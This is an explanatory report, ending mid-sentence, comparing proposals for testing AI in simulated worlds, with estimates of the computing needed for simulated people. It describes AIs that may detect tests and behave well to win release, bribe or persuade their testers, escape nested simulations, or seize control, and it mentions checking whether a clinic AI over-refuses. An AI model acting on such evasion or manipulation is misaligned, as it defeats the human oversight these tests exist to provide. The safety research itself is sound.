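# Human-level AI and the simulation of human populations: which comes first, and what that means for testing AI in simulated worlds

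## What does it mean for human-level AI to come before population simulation?

A simulation-based test runs an AI in an artificial world to learn how it would act, or what it would cause, in the real one. Several proposals for making advanced AI safe rely on such tests. Some of them need a simulated world with enough people to represent a society, so they assume that someone will be able to simulate those people by the time an AI needs the test.

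Suppose a developer's newest AI can do the work of a capable person, but the best simulation available holds a town of only 20,000. Before releasing the AI into a world of eight billion people, the developer wants to know what it would do there. In the simulated town, the AI can run a shop, join the council, and perhaps become mayor. But the town has no central bank or army, so the test yields no evidence about what the AI would do if it gained control of either. The developer can wait for a bigger simulation or rely on the test in the town.

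*AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, an essay on Cold Takes, a blog about the risks of advanced AI, argues that an AI may behave well while people have power over it but differently once it could take power from them. Nobody has a clean way to check the second case in advance. Testing the AI in a simulated world is one way to try, because it gets a chance to take power there without the power being real.

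Human-level AI here means an AI that can do nearly all the mental work a capable person can. Superhuman AI is clearly better than the best people at nearly all mental work. Forecasters often use other definitions, some much stricter, and a date forecast for one definition does not apply to another. A population simulation is a computer model of many individual people and their interactions. A simulated person is one individual in that model, represented in any amount of detail.

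### How many people, and how lifelike

This comparison takes its minimum for "many" from the philosopher Bradford Saad, whose *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* (2023) requires at least tens of thousands of minds, some cognitive processing within each, and interactions between them. The developer's town barely meets this minimum. The next sizes up are a nation and then the world. *Local dynamical survival analysis and human sensor networks for epidemic tracking* describes a model of national size, Epicast, a disease model from Los Alamos National Laboratory that moves more than 320 million agents through American homes, schools and workplaces.

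A nation of 320 million has 16,000 times as many people as the town, a difference of a little over four orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The world's population of eight billion is only 25 times larger than that nation's. If the computing power needed grows in proportion to the number of people, a developer who can simulate the United States would need only 25 times as much to simulate everybody.

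The number of simulated people is not a good measure on its own, though, because a crude person takes far less computing power to simulate than a lifelike one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a text on language models that take actions, describes large social simulation as a trade-off between computing power, running time, the number of agents and the accuracy of each. Here, that accuracy is called fidelity, meaning how closely simulated people behave like real ones. It comes in four levels.

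The crudest simulated people are agents that follow coded rules. *An open-data-driven agent-based model to simulate infectious disease outbreaks* explains that each agent uses its rules to pick an action at every time step, such as a direction to walk in. *Simulating nationwide coupled disease and fear spread in an agent-based model* describes one model in which 1,800 agents move about a grid and can pass both disease and fear to agents in neighbouring squares. A frightened agent can only flee, isolate itself or carry on as before. An AI placed among such agents could not bribe or befriend one of them unless a programmer had written a rule that allowed it.

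Language-model personas can at least hold a conversation. A large language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on a great deal of it, and a persona is such a model playing a particular person. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model trained on somebody's diary, which can convincingly reproduce the diarist's style and opinions. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely make one up. They say this is because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it, so the model is likely to fail in situations unlike those in the text.

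A functional equivalent of a human mind would not fail there, because it would decide, learn and make mistakes as a person would, even in situations nobody had prepared it for, whatever its internal workings. For example, a simulated shopkeeper might find that the AI has opened a rival shop across the street. She might spend the winter teaching herself bookkeeping, get it half right, and complain to the council. She would do all this without a script, and a real shopkeeper might do roughly the same.

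A brain emulation goes further and reproduces a particular brain's workings from its measured structure. The best example so far is the fruit fly. Zanichelli and colleagues report that models of the fly's entire brain, built on its wiring diagram, correctly predicted neural responses behind feeding and grooming. For humans, they report only supercomputer runs that test whether the scale is feasible. They call a model a "simulation" if it matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing the causes inside it, and an "emulation" if the inner causes match too. This report uses "simulation" more loosely, so a population simulation can consist of emulations.

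The four levels are not a strict ranking, because a poor emulation could be a worse stand-in for a person than a good functional equivalent. A model can have the right anatomy and still predict behaviour badly, and Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate quantity to be measured against the biological original. Fidelity here concerns only behaviour, so it doesn't settle whether anyone in the simulation is conscious, which matters a great deal for whether it would be right to run it. Saad thinks large simulations of rudimentary minds are already feasible, but gives only about a 60% chance that large simulations with conscious minds will become feasible, even if technical progress continues through the next century.

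### Three purposes of a test

A developer might put an AI among simulated people for quite different reasons, and the demands on the people differ accordingly.

One purpose is to observe whether the AI lies, hoards resources, or tries to disable the people in charge of it. Saad discusses this as virtual boxing, in which developers keep a potentially dangerous system inside a simulated environment until they have checked whether it is safe to release. The simulated people give the AI somebody to deal with, and they need to be good enough to draw out the behaviour in question. Saad notes the familiar problem that the AI might recognise that it is being tested, behave safely in order to get out, and turn on people afterwards. This recognition is called evaluation awareness.

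Another purpose is to observe the AI's effects on a society. An AI might never lie and still leave people poorer or less free. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) proposes a system that would show users examples of the worlds an AI would steer towards, with statistics on the wealth, health and intelligence of the people in them. The examples show the future that would best meet the AI's goal according to its own model of the world, which helps users understand what the goal amounts to. Hibbard does not claim that they would be accurate forecasts. Predicting what would really happen to eight billion people requires more than that, because every error in how the simulated people react becomes an error in the prediction.

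The remaining purpose is to make the AI unsure whether it is being tested. The developer places simulations inside simulations, so that an AI which believes it has escaped or been let out may only have reached the next layer. The hope is that, with enough practice at this, even an AI that really is out in the world will hesitate to seize control because it might still be in a test. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this hoped-for result anthropic capture, where the AI behaves well because it thinks it may be in a simulation whose makers reward good behaviour. If Anyone Builds It's *What if we make it think it’s in a simulation?* describes the idea and doubts that it would help, since AIs can already tell in many circumstances that they are being tested, and reality is far larger and more detailed than an imitation of it. For this purpose, the simulated population only has to convince the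 AI, even if it is useless for statistics.

The effect of an AI suspecting that it is in a simulation depends on what the simulation is for. The suspicion can ruin a test of the AI's conduct, because good behaviour then proves little. If the developer wants doubt to restrain the AI, however, the suspicion is the aim. Hibbard argues that it need not matter in his system, because the AI's goals refer only to the simulated world and so give it no motive to deceive anyone in order to reach the real one. His argument holds only if the designers have managed to define the AI's goals in this way.

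### Measuring the computing power

Computing power is measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). Each operation adds or multiplies numbers with a decimal point. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with simplified neurons takes around 0.1 petaFLOP/s, which is 10^14 FLOP/s, or a hundred trillion operations per second. A single current chip is fast enough for that but lacks the memory to hold the model, so FLOP/s measure only part of what a simulation requires.

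If a computer supplies C FLOP/s and one simulated person needs c FLOP/s to live at normal speed, the computer can run at most

N = C / c

people at normal speed. At half speed it can run twice as many, and a simulated year then takes two real ones. The trade-off between computing power, time, numbers and accuracy is all in this fraction: better fidelity usually means a larger c, and everything else has to give way.

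C and c refer to inference, which means running an AI that already exists. Training is the earlier process that produces the AI by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers using many examples. Saad points out that advanced agents are expensive to train but comparatively cheap to run, so high training costs may hinder large social simulations less than one might expect. A company that can afford to train one human-level AI can probably run many copies of it, though the copies might or might not make convincing townspeople.

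### Why faithful people cannot come first

A faithful simulation of a capable adult, whether a functional equivalent or an accurate brain emulation, would be able to do the mental work that adult can do. A program that can do a capable person's mental work is by definition a human-level AI. The first faithfully simulated adult is therefore either the first human-level AI or a later one. Saad uses the same reasoning in a scenario set in 2090, where brain emulations can perform any cognitive task that humans can simply because they emulate human brains.

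The argument extends to populations in one step. Let T_AI be the date of the first human-level AI, and T(N, f) the first date on which somebody can simulate N people at fidelity f. The gap is the difference between them:

gap = T(N, f) − T_AI

For f high enough to count as faithful, T(1, f) cannot be earlier than T_AI, for the reason just given. T(N, f) cannot be earlier than T(1, f), because anyone who can simulate a town can simulate one resident. The gap is therefore zero or positive. This follows from the definitions alone, so at high fidelity only the length of the gap is uncertain.

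The argument is open to several objections. A faithfully simulated toddler would not be human-level AI, but a society consists largely of adults. The objection is stronger if human-level AI must match professionals in every occupation, since a simulated accountant could not perform surgery. But a faithfully simulated nation would also include surgeons, so the population as a whole would still meet this stricter definition. An emulation that runs a thousand times slower than life could reasonably be denied the label "human-level", because it would need almost three years to think through one day. It would also be no use for the test, because simulating a single year would take a millennium.

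A more serious way out is to ask for less fidelity. A simulated person might match real people in how they vote or catch influenza but match them poorly in everything else. The argument allows such simulated people to arrive decades before human-level AI, and the crudest ones already exist. *A Flexible Large Scale Distributed Agent Based Epidemic Model* (Parker, 2007) described a disease model that could handle several hundred million agents. *A Distributed Platform for Global-Scale Agent-Based Models of Disease Transmission* (Parker and Epstein, 2011) raised that to several billion. Language-model personas followed in *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025), which presented a system that combines full language models with smaller imitations of them that need less computation.

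Human-level AI also does not imply the ability to simulate people faithfully. An AI can do a bookkeeper's accounts without a bookkeeper's boredom, grudges or mistakes, and a simulated society has to reproduce things like grudges. Researchers could ask the AI to play a bookkeeper, but how well it would do so is an empirical question. So the gap between human-level AI and faithful simulation could last even after computing power stops being the obstacle. It could also be very short. Saad leaves open the possibility that the first human-level AIs will be brain emulations, in which case the first faithful simulation of a person would arrive at the same time as the first human-level AI.

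Saad also considers the possibility that large research simulations will never be run, because superintelligent AI might arrive first and do the same research better. He doesn't think anyone should be confident of that outcome. A superintelligent system would still have limited computing power and might itself use simulations to approximate what it cannot calculate exactly. Safety concerns might also lead developers to demand extensive simulated testing before release, which would push them to build the simulations sooner and shorten the gap.

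The kind of simulated people that the developer with the town of 20,000 needs depends on what the test is meant to find out. If the AI is to manage vaccine supplies and the worry is how an epidemic would spread under its plan, rule-following agents may be enough, and these have been simulated at the scale of the world's population since 2011. If the worry is that the AI could talk a parliament into handing over control, the test needs simulated legislators who give way to arguments, flattery and threats about as readily as real ones do. That test could come before human-level AI if language-model personas are close enough to real legislators, but not if it needs functional equivalents of them.

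## How would an AI be tested in a simulated world?

People who propose such tests have written mostly about how to keep the AI inside the simulated world, and much less about the people it would meet there. Readers usually have to infer from the rest of the design what those people must be able to do.

### A world that nothing leaks out of

The philosopher David Chalmers called his version the leakproof singularity. A "singularity" here is a runaway process in which each generation of AIs designs a better one. A blog report of one of his talks, *the leakproof singularity* (2009), lists the rules: create the AI in a simulated world, go slowly, let no information in from outside, and allow no "red pills". (In the film *The Matrix*, a character swallows a red pill and wakes up outside the simulation.) Developers would watch from outside, perhaps for several generations of AIs, and give the AIs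 access to the real world only if they seemed benign.

Chalmers himself concluded that no such world could be truly leakproof. Hibbard summarises the conclusion as information inevitably flowing in both directions. Some has to flow out, because developers must observe the simulation to learn anything from it, and whatever they see can influence them. The developers can also release the AI, so a superhuman AI that can talk to them could describe the diseases it would cure if they let it out, and point out how many people will die while they decide. Even without talking to them, an AI that has read enough human writing to understand human psychology could behave inside the simulation in whatever way would make them want to release it.

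Developers would therefore have to keep out information about people, so they couldn't talk to the AIs or give them human texts. Even then, a clever enough AI may learn something about the designer from the simulated world's design. Chalmers thought confining a vastly superhuman AI this way was almost certainly hopeless. He still recommended virtual worlds for the early stages, when the AIs are not so far ahead of people, because developers would probably get at least some time to observe them safely. If the AIs turned out badly, he would slow the simulation and leave them isolated. He was reluctant to switch it off because they might be conscious.

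A leakproof world needs no simulated humans, because the AIs can be its only inhabitants. Lifelike humans would break the rule against letting information in. Suppose the developers add a shopkeeper who is realistic enough to hold a grudge and be flattered out of it. The AI can practise on her, and after a simulated year it will know a good deal about what makes people give way, including the developers watching from outside. With cruder inhabitants, the AI learns less about humans, but the developers also learn less about how it would treat humans, so a designer has to trade containment against fidelity.

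Chalmers also noted that simulating something like an entire physical world would take an enormous amount of processing, so he suggested a world with simple physics and minds that run as separate programs, much as video games work today. An AI in such a world could dissect its own body without finding a brain. That would make it harder for the AI to improve itself, which a cautious developer might welcome.

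### Worlds inside worlds

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom considered nested virtual worlds, in which an AI that escapes one layer reaches only the next. They wrote mainly about what they called an oracle AI, which Hibbard describes as an AI that acts only by giving people information.

If the simulated worlds are nested, the innermost can be a village, but the next one out has to look like a place where somebody would build a simulated village, with computers, an office and staff. An AI that has just escaped from the village will want to know whether the staff are its real makers. It might read their old messages, or ask one of them about a colleague's holiday and then ask the colleague. The simulated staff must therefore pass as AI developers while an AI that may be cleverer than they are checks their stories against each other. They don't need to be statistically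 representative of developers or of any other group.

The number of simulated people needed depends on how much of the world the AI can access. An AI that can reach only an office network may need to meet a few dozen people. One that seems to have internet access will expect to find billions of people online, so the designers have to simulate them or invent a reason why the connection is down. Whether the AI would believe the simulation was real, and whether any doubts about it would restrain the AI, are separate questions.

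### Inspecting the future after the run

Hibbard accepts that his simulated world will be full of information about humans, since it is meant to show what an AI would do to them. He focuses on stopping the AI from using that information on people outside the simulation. Chapter 9 of *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* describes the test as a sequence of steps.

The test begins with a model of the real world. An AI called π_model observes people and physical objects for a period that the designers choose, then outputs a program that predicts what it would observe next. For safety, π_model never acts. But the program must also predict how people respond to an AI, which π_model can learn only by observing people interact with one. Hibbard therefore has "many safe, human-level surrogate AI agents" communicate with each human in words and pictures while π_model watches. These agents are independent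 of π_model and of each other.

π_model then chooses the program that best explains what it saw:

q* = argmax over q of P(h | q) · ρ(q)

Here h is the record of actions and observations so far, and P(h | q) is the probability that program q would have produced that record. ρ(q) is how plausible q was before any evidence, and it is higher for shorter programs. Suppose the surrogates advise 1,000 people to see a doctor and 900 of them go. A program that gives each person a 90% chance of going will score higher than one that gives 50%, unless it needs much more code. Hibbard concedes that finding the best program would take far more computing power than anyone could build. A real system would have to approximate, perhaps starting from ready-made code for known physical, biological, economic and social processes.

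Next, the designers put the proposed AI, π′, into the simulated world that the model provides. At each step t,

a(t+1) = π′(h(t))

o(t+1) is drawn with probability P(o | h(t), a(t+1), q*)

The AI chooses an action based on everything that has happened so far. The model then draws an observation at random, and both go into the record. For example, the AI might announce that it will close half the country's hospitals, and the model might give a 70% chance of protests. The draw decides whether protests happen in this run, and the AI responds to the result. The loop continues until a date fixed in advance. The simulated people are all part of one learned program, so Hibbard's test need not have a separate mind for every citizen. A program might predict the protest without working out the details of any particular protester's life.

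Because the draws are random, one run shows only one possible future. Hibbard therefore wants to run the same test many times, as weather forecasters do, to produce an ensemble. He had already worked on software for exploring weather simulations, and he proposes a similar tool here. Users could zoom in on a map, move backwards and forwards in time, compare several futures side by side in a grid, and calculate statistics for each run. If the AI ended up controlling the food supply in 12 runs out of 100, for example, its designers would have reason to worry.

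The testers look at none of this until every run has finished, to guard against bribery. The AI may discover from the model that people have built a testing system and that it is inside that system. It could then leave a message in its own world, offering to work for the testers in the real one if they alter the simulation in its favour. They could accept if they read the message while the simulation was running, but afterwards there would be no simulation left to alter. An AI clever enough to think of the bribe would presumably realise this too.

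Hibbard still worries that testers could be tempted by what a superhuman assistant could do for them privately, even if the AI offers them nothing. He compares the problem to nuclear weapons, where people may be the weakest part of the safety system. He wants test results published so that a tester who makes a private arrangement is more likely to be caught.

The design also explains why Hibbard does not offer these futures as forecasts. The AI plans with the learned model, and the same model generates the world's reactions, so a mistake in the model misleads the AI and its testers in the same way. Suppose the model wrongly implies that people don't mind being moved to another city. An AI whose goal is to shorten journeys to work moves everybody, and the simulated people are content. The designers can see that the AI moves everybody, which may be enough for them to reject its goal, but they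 can't see the riots that would follow in the real world.

The model also has to extrapolate, because it learns how people respond to human-level surrogates, while the AIs Hibbard most wants to test are superhuman. If a superhuman AI can persuade people by methods that no surrogate tried, the model has no observations of how people react to those methods.

Hibbard's test world depends on observations that the surrogates collect, so human-level AI must exist and have spent some time in conversation with humanity before that world can be built. The test therefore comes too late to check the first human-level AI, but it could still be in time for superhuman AI. In *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Hibbard generally defers to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045.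 Those dates could leave up to sixteen years to collect the observations. But the surrogates have to be safe before they start talking to everyone, and somebody would need another way to establish that, because this test would not yet be available.

### A village without computers

Jacob Cannell would try much harder to keep human knowledge out of the simulated world. He proposed this in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong. Cannell expects human-level AI to learn from its surroundings much as a brain does. If so, an AI that grows up in a world with no computers will have no concept of a simulation and no reason to suspect it is in one. He calls such a world a simbox, short for simulation sandbox.

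Small societies of AIs would live and die in a simulated world, or simbox, mostly in historical or fantasy settings. Magic would replace technology, so an AI could still discover something as dangerous as a nuclear weapon without being taught physics. The simplest simbox would be a text game in which the AIs type commands and a language model replies with descriptions. Later versions might resemble *Minecraft*, and the most elaborate would look real.

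In the most ambitious version, the AIs cooperate and compete until one of them acquires enough magic to control the world. It can then either sacrifice its own life to bring all the others back to life and give them lasting power, or rule permanently to their detriment. Panels of human judges score how far each AI acts in the interests of the others. The judges can inspect its thoughts as well as its actions, but their scores never enter the simulation, so the AIs cannot learn to please them. Cannell also suggests copying the losing AIs from several worlds and asking them which winner's world they would rather live in.

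An AI could still suspect a test without having heard of computers. If its religion teaches that a god rewards kind people after death, it has a selfish reason to be kind, and the judges can't tell whether it cares about anyone. Cannell regards this as a bigger difficulty than escape. He would give the simulated world a religion without divine judgement, or one whose god judges by rules that have little to do with kindness. His example is the Aztec religion, which had a special paradise for people who drowned or were struck by lightning. He is only moderately hopeful, because so many human cultures came to believe in some form of judgement after death. But he thinks Confucianism and some Greek philosophy show that a society can do without that belief.

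The villagers in a simbox are AIs of the same general kind as the one being judged. They need to want things, so that the winner's choice matters to them, and the losers need to understand enough to compare one world with another. Their behavior does not need to match how real people vote or shop. The full version therefore requires human-level AI but no further progress in simulating people. For this proposal, a suitable simulated population could be available almost as soon as human-level AI is.

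The populations would be small. Cannell estimated in 2022 that an early human-level AI would need 100 to 1,000 high-end GPUs, the chips that most AI runs on. A cluster of 1,000 could run 100 to 1,000 such AIs at normal speed or faster, but only if they shared most of their skills and memories to save space. Because these AIs would be near-copies of each other, Cannell suggests putting them in separate worlds, which leaves each world with fewer inhabitants. He thinks that designers can fake large crowds fairly easily, and that even a world with one real AI could be useful. By his estimates, a developer would need 20 to 200 of these clusters to fill the town of 20,000 with real AIs.

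Cannell's tests are mainly of AI designs, and the AI that eventually works in the real world would be trained again outside the simbox. He hopes this will take as little as one extra training run. But the tested AIs would have been brought up as villagers who learned about magic, while the working AI would have been brought up on human knowledge. If upbringing affects an AI's character as much as design does, kindness in the simulated village is only weak evidence that an AI of the same design would be kind in an office. This objection is harder to dismiss because Cannell himself argues that the training environment largely determines what sort of mind develops.

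The simbox also doesn't suit an AI that already knows about simulations. Cannell says that developers should not try to contain a superhuman AI that has absorbed much of the internet and knows it is in a simulation, partly because its knowledge could spoil the test. Language models learn from text that often mentions computers. In 2022, Cannell doubted that the transformer, the design behind these models, would reach human level in its existing form. If human-level AI does turn out to be a language model, its developers would have to train a separate version on data that leaves out the modern world, and then argue that the two versions are similar enough for the test results to apply to the original.

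### A city of digital citizens

*CERN for AGI* (Bojić, Cinelli and colleagues, 2023) instead proposes a virtual city populated by language models. These "digital citizens" would move around freely, talk, choose their own activities and look for others who share their interests. The name refers to the European particle physics laboratory because the project would be similarly ambitious and involve researchers from many fields.

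Each citizen has a personality based on the Big Five, a psychological model that describes people by their openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Computer vision lets the citizens see the city, and game theory guides their decisions when the outcome depends on what others do. Bojić and colleagues suggest building the city with a video-game engine such as Unity, or with specialised software for large urban simulations. They chose ten theories and methods for the design from a list of more than 200.

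They want to use the city for two of the purposes a simulated world can serve. Developers would watch how advanced AIs behave there and correct them, and trustworthy AIs might act as teachers and controllers for the others. Developers would also test the effects of AI on healthcare, education, government and commerce before introducing it in the real world. The second purpose requires much more realistic citizens than the first. To test whether an AI lies to people, developers may only need citizens who ask it questions and sometimes believe the answers. To test its effect on a school system, they need citizens who take their children out of bad schools about as often as real parents do, and five personality scores aren't enough to ensure that.

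The proposal is theoretical, with no experiment and no stated population size. Bojić and colleagues acknowledge that a virtual city may leave out much of what makes real societies unpredictable, and that the citizens may reproduce or exaggerate biases in their training data. Such biases are a bigger problem when the AI under test is also a language model. If the AI and the citizens have learned from similar text that people rarely read contracts, the AI may exploit this, and the citizens may fail to object for the same reason. The city would then show less conflict than a real one, where at least some people would get legal help.

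It is also somewhat unclear who is being tested, because the citizens are sometimes the environment and sometimes stand for the advanced AIs themselves. A developer would have to separate the two roles before learning much from a result. If a citizen starts cheating its neighbours, that might be a warning about the AI, or the AI might be giving a fairly good imitation of a dishonest citizen.

Bojić and colleagues point to working systems that resemble small parts of their city. One is AI Town, a virtual town where AI characters chat and socialise and human visitors can join in. It shows that the basic technology exists, though it is still some way from a simulation that a government could use to predict what would happen to its schools.

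### One simulated user at a time

A test with simulated users is much simpler to build than a simulated city. In HAICOSYSTEM, an early testing environment of this kind from 2024, one language model plays a person with a goal. The AI under test talks to that person and uses simulated tools, and the researchers check the interaction for unsafe behaviour.

A simulated user might falsely claim to be a patient's daughter and ask a clinic's AI for the patient's records. The AI has a tool that can retrieve them. The user has to remember her story, answer questions about it, and become impatient if the AI refuses. A language-model persona can plausibly do that, and it does not matter much if the same persona would be bad at raising a child or choosing a pension. The researchers can then repeat the conversation with a user who really is the daughter, to see whether the AI is so cautious that it refuses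 everybody.

Developers can run such a test on the systems they have now, because simulating the people in it doesn't require human-level AI. Its results cover only the conversation and the tools. The AI at the clinic may handle every simulated daughter correctly and still change how a whole country uses its doctors, because patients who trust it stop making appointments. Testers won't see this effect, however many separate conversations they run, if the simulated users never meet, compare advice or change their habits.

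The table compares the proposals by purpose, population and fidelity. The proposals often don't specify population or fidelity, so several entries are inferences from the designs.

| Proposal | Purpose | Number of simulated people | Fidelity needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chalmers's leakproof world | Observe whether AIs are benign before giving them access to the real world | None besides the AIs themselves | None; lifelike humans would teach the AI about its keepers |
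| Nested worlds of Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom | Leave an escaped AI unsure whether it has reached the real world | As many as the AI can check on | Good enough to convince the AI under questioning |
| Hibbard's decision support system | Show which futures a proposed AI would steer towards | Not stated; surrogates communicating with each human suggests the whole population | A learned model of human behaviour, good enough to expose a bad goal; accurate forecasts would need more |
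| Cannell's simbox | Find AI designs that produce altruistic AIs | About 100 to 1,000 AIs per 1,000 GPUs, spread over several worlds; at least one per world | Human-level AIs with wishes of their own, which need not resemble real humans closely |
| Digital city of Bojić and colleagues | Observe and correct AIs; try out their effects on society | Not stated | Language-model personas for conduct; realistic collective behaviour for social effects |
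| HAICOSYSTEM | Check how an AI treats users while it has tools | One user in a conversation | A language-model persona that can keep to its story |

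## How much computing does a simulated population need?

The computing power for a simulated population is mostly a matter of multiplication:

F = N × c × s + E

F is the computing power needed, in FLOP/s. N and c are still the number of simulated people and the FLOP/s that each needs at normal speed. The speed of the simulation relative to real time is s, so at s = 1 a simulated day takes a day, and at s = 10 it takes 2.4 hours. E is the cost of the surroundings, which include buildings, weather, roads, computers and anything else the people might come across. (The AI under test needs computing power as well, but if it costs about as much as one person, it hardly matters in a town of 20,000.)

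Running a simulation faster requires more chips at once, but a simulated year takes the same number of operations whether the simulation takes a week or a century to run it. A developer who wants to see ten years of consequences within a month must run the simulation at 120 times real time (s = 120), which requires 120 times as many chips as running it in real time. Repeating the test, as Hibbard proposes, increases the number of operations, so simulating 100 possible futures takes 100 times as many as simulating one.

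The developer chooses N and s. Most of the uncertainty is in c, which could range from about 100 FLOP/s to perhaps 10^22 FLOP/s, depending on the simulation's fidelity.

### What one simulated person costs

A rule-following agent needs almost no computing power. Suppose it checks who is nearby, decides whether to move, and updates its health once every simulated minute, and that this takes 6,000 operations. It then needs 100 FLOP/s. A programmer could easily write an agent that needs a hundred times more, but even 10,000 FLOP/s is trivial for a modern chip.

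For a language-model persona, the cost depends on how much text it handles and how large the model is. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model's size is its number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. For each token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so

c = 2 × parameters × tokens per simulated day / 86,400

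where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. Take a model with 100 billion parameters, and a persona that reads, thinks and says 50,000 tokens a day, about as much text as a short novel. Each token takes 2 × 10^11 operations, so a day takes 10^16, and c is about 1.2 × 10^11 FLOP/s.

These inputs are also assumptions, and reasonable people could choose very different ones. A persona that uses 1,000 tokens a day and runs on a model with 8 billion parameters would need only about 2 × 10^8 FLOP/s. That may be enough to simulate somebody who goes to work, buys lunch and occasionally votes. A persona that thinks at 50 tokens a second around the clock, using the larger model, would need 10^13 FLOP/s. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, only that fraction counts.

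Nobody has built a functional equivalent of a human mind, so estimates of how much computing one would need start from the brain. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and considered four ways to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does.

The mechanistic method adds up the computation needed to model the brain's parts. If a brain has 10^14 synapses (the connections between neurons), each synapse passes on one signal a second, and modelling a signal takes ten operations, the total is 10^15 FLOP/s. Real estimates are much more complicated, but this example shows why they vary so much. If all three numbers were too high by a factor of ten, the total would be too high by a factor of a thousand. Carlsmith finds it plausible that between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s is enough.

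The functional method estimates how much computing the whole brain would need by scaling up from a part that computers can already imitate. Researchers have done this with the retina and the visual cortex. Carlsmith gives these estimates less weight, partly because the retina may be quite unlike the rest of the brain. He treats the visual-cortex estimates as weak evidence that the mechanistic range is not far too low.

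The limit method uses physical limits to put an upper bound on how much the brain can compute. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If each operation erases at least one bit, that is also the most operations the brain can perform in a second. Carlsmith does not consider the method airtight, but he thinks matching the brain is unlikely to take more computation than such limits allow. The communication method uses the amount of information moving around the brain as evidence of how much it can compute. Carlsmith discusses this method only briefly and has not vetted the estimates.

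Overall, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 10^21. He describes the numbers as back-of-the-envelope calculations, and warns that the experts he spoke to may have been unusually sympathetic to low figures. But the true minimum could also be lower, because the brain's method may not be the one that needs the least computing. Cannell's estimate for his simbox is one to ten GPUs per human-level AI. If each GPU performs 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, that is 2 × 10^15 to 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which is also inside Carlsmith's range.

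Carlsmith's estimate covers the computing needed to perform tasks, but a functional equivalent of a person must also reproduce that person's grudges and mistakes. In a real brain, the same synapses handle both a task like bookkeeping and an emotion like resentment, so a fairly complete brain model might reproduce both without extra computing. But a method that does the bookkeeping with less computing may not reproduce the resentment. Progress that reduces the computing needed for human-level AI therefore won't necessarily reduce the computing needed to simulate people faithfully.

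Brain emulations probably need more computing. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sorts them into levels by how much detail they reproduce. A developer can estimate the computing needed at one level by multiplying the number of parts to simulate by the computing each part needs. Participants in a workshop on emulation tended to expect that success would require modeling every neuron's spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send each other. They thought it might also require modeling the state of the cell membranes and the concentrations of some chemicals.

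A spike-level emulation might update all 10^14 synapses a thousand times a second, whether or not a signal is passing, and spend ten operations on each update, for a total of 10^18 FLOP/s. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 10^14 FLOP/s for a mouse brain with simplified neurons. Scaling that from about 70 million neurons to the human 86 billion gives a somewhat lower total of roughly 10^17 FLOP/s.

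If simulating the membranes and chemicals requires 10,000 times as much computation per update, the emulation needs 10^22 FLOP/s. The factor of 10,000 is a guess, and nobody knows how much of this detail affects behaviour. The result can be above the Landauer ceiling for the brain itself because a computer has to calculate how the chemicals move, which a brain doesn't have to do.

### The cost of everyone who has ever lived

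Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, estimated the cost of a much larger population. He wanted to know whether a technologically mature civilisation could simulate the entire mental history of humankind, and he put the cost at roughly 10^33 to 10^36 operations. A footnote gives the factors:

100 billion people × 50 years each × 30 million seconds a year × 10^14 to 10^17 operations a second

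Multiplying the first three factors gives 1.5 × 10^20 seconds of human life. The full product is 1.5 × 10^34 to 1.5 × 10^37 operations, about 15 times the range Bostrom published.

The slip does not weaken Bostrom's argument. He imagines a computer with the mass of a large planet, performing 10^42 operations a second, and says it could simulate all of human history using less than a millionth of its power for one second. With the corrected upper figure, it would need 15 millionths. Bostrom had already said that an error of several orders of magnitude would not matter much.

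His figures for a single brain come from two of the approaches that Carlsmith later examined. The 10^14 figure is an estimate for the retina scaled up to the whole brain, and the top of the range is based on the number of synapses and how often they fire.

Bostrom's total is in operations rather than operations per second, so it doesn't depend on how fast the simulation runs. It covers five trillion years of human life, which eight billion people would live through in about 600 years. Simulating today's population for 600 years would therefore take about as much computing as simulating everybody who has ever lived.

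### Surroundings on demand

Bostrom's estimate leaves out E, the computing needed for the environment, because he thinks simulating the brains would take most of the computing. Simulating the universe down to the quantum level is infeasible without new physics, but a simulation only needs enough detail that its inhabitants notice nothing wrong. Its makers could omit the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior and store little more about distant stars than astronomers can observe. Ordinary objects in inhabited places might have to be simulated continuously, but a bacterium would need to be simulated only while someone was looking at it under a microscope, because people can rarely check whether what they see there is consistent with the parts they haven't looked at.

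The simulator has to predict where people will look. Bostrom assumes that it could track what every simulated person believes, detect when someone was about to use a microscope, and fill in the detail in time. If it made a mistake, it could edit the brains of the people who had noticed, or go back a few seconds and rerun the scene.

Generating detail only on demand saves the most computing when the inhabitants examine little of their world, but an AI under test might examine a great deal. If it orders soil samples from 10,000 farms, the simulator has to generate results that are consistent with each other and with the local harvest, then store them in case the AI requests them again. The computing required is probably still small compared with simulating 10,000 brains at 10^15 FLOP/s each, but it may not be small compared with simulating 10,000 rule-following farmers.

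Bostrom notes that computers are an exception. People build them so that microscopic events produce results anyone can check, so a simulation may have to represent them continuously, down to the individual logic elements. He is not worried about the extra computation, because present computers are negligible by the standards of the civilisation he has in mind. But a developer in the 2020s would have to run the simulation on present computers, so the extra computation could be a serious problem.

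### A town, a nation and the world

At Carlsmith's central figure, eight billion people living in real time need

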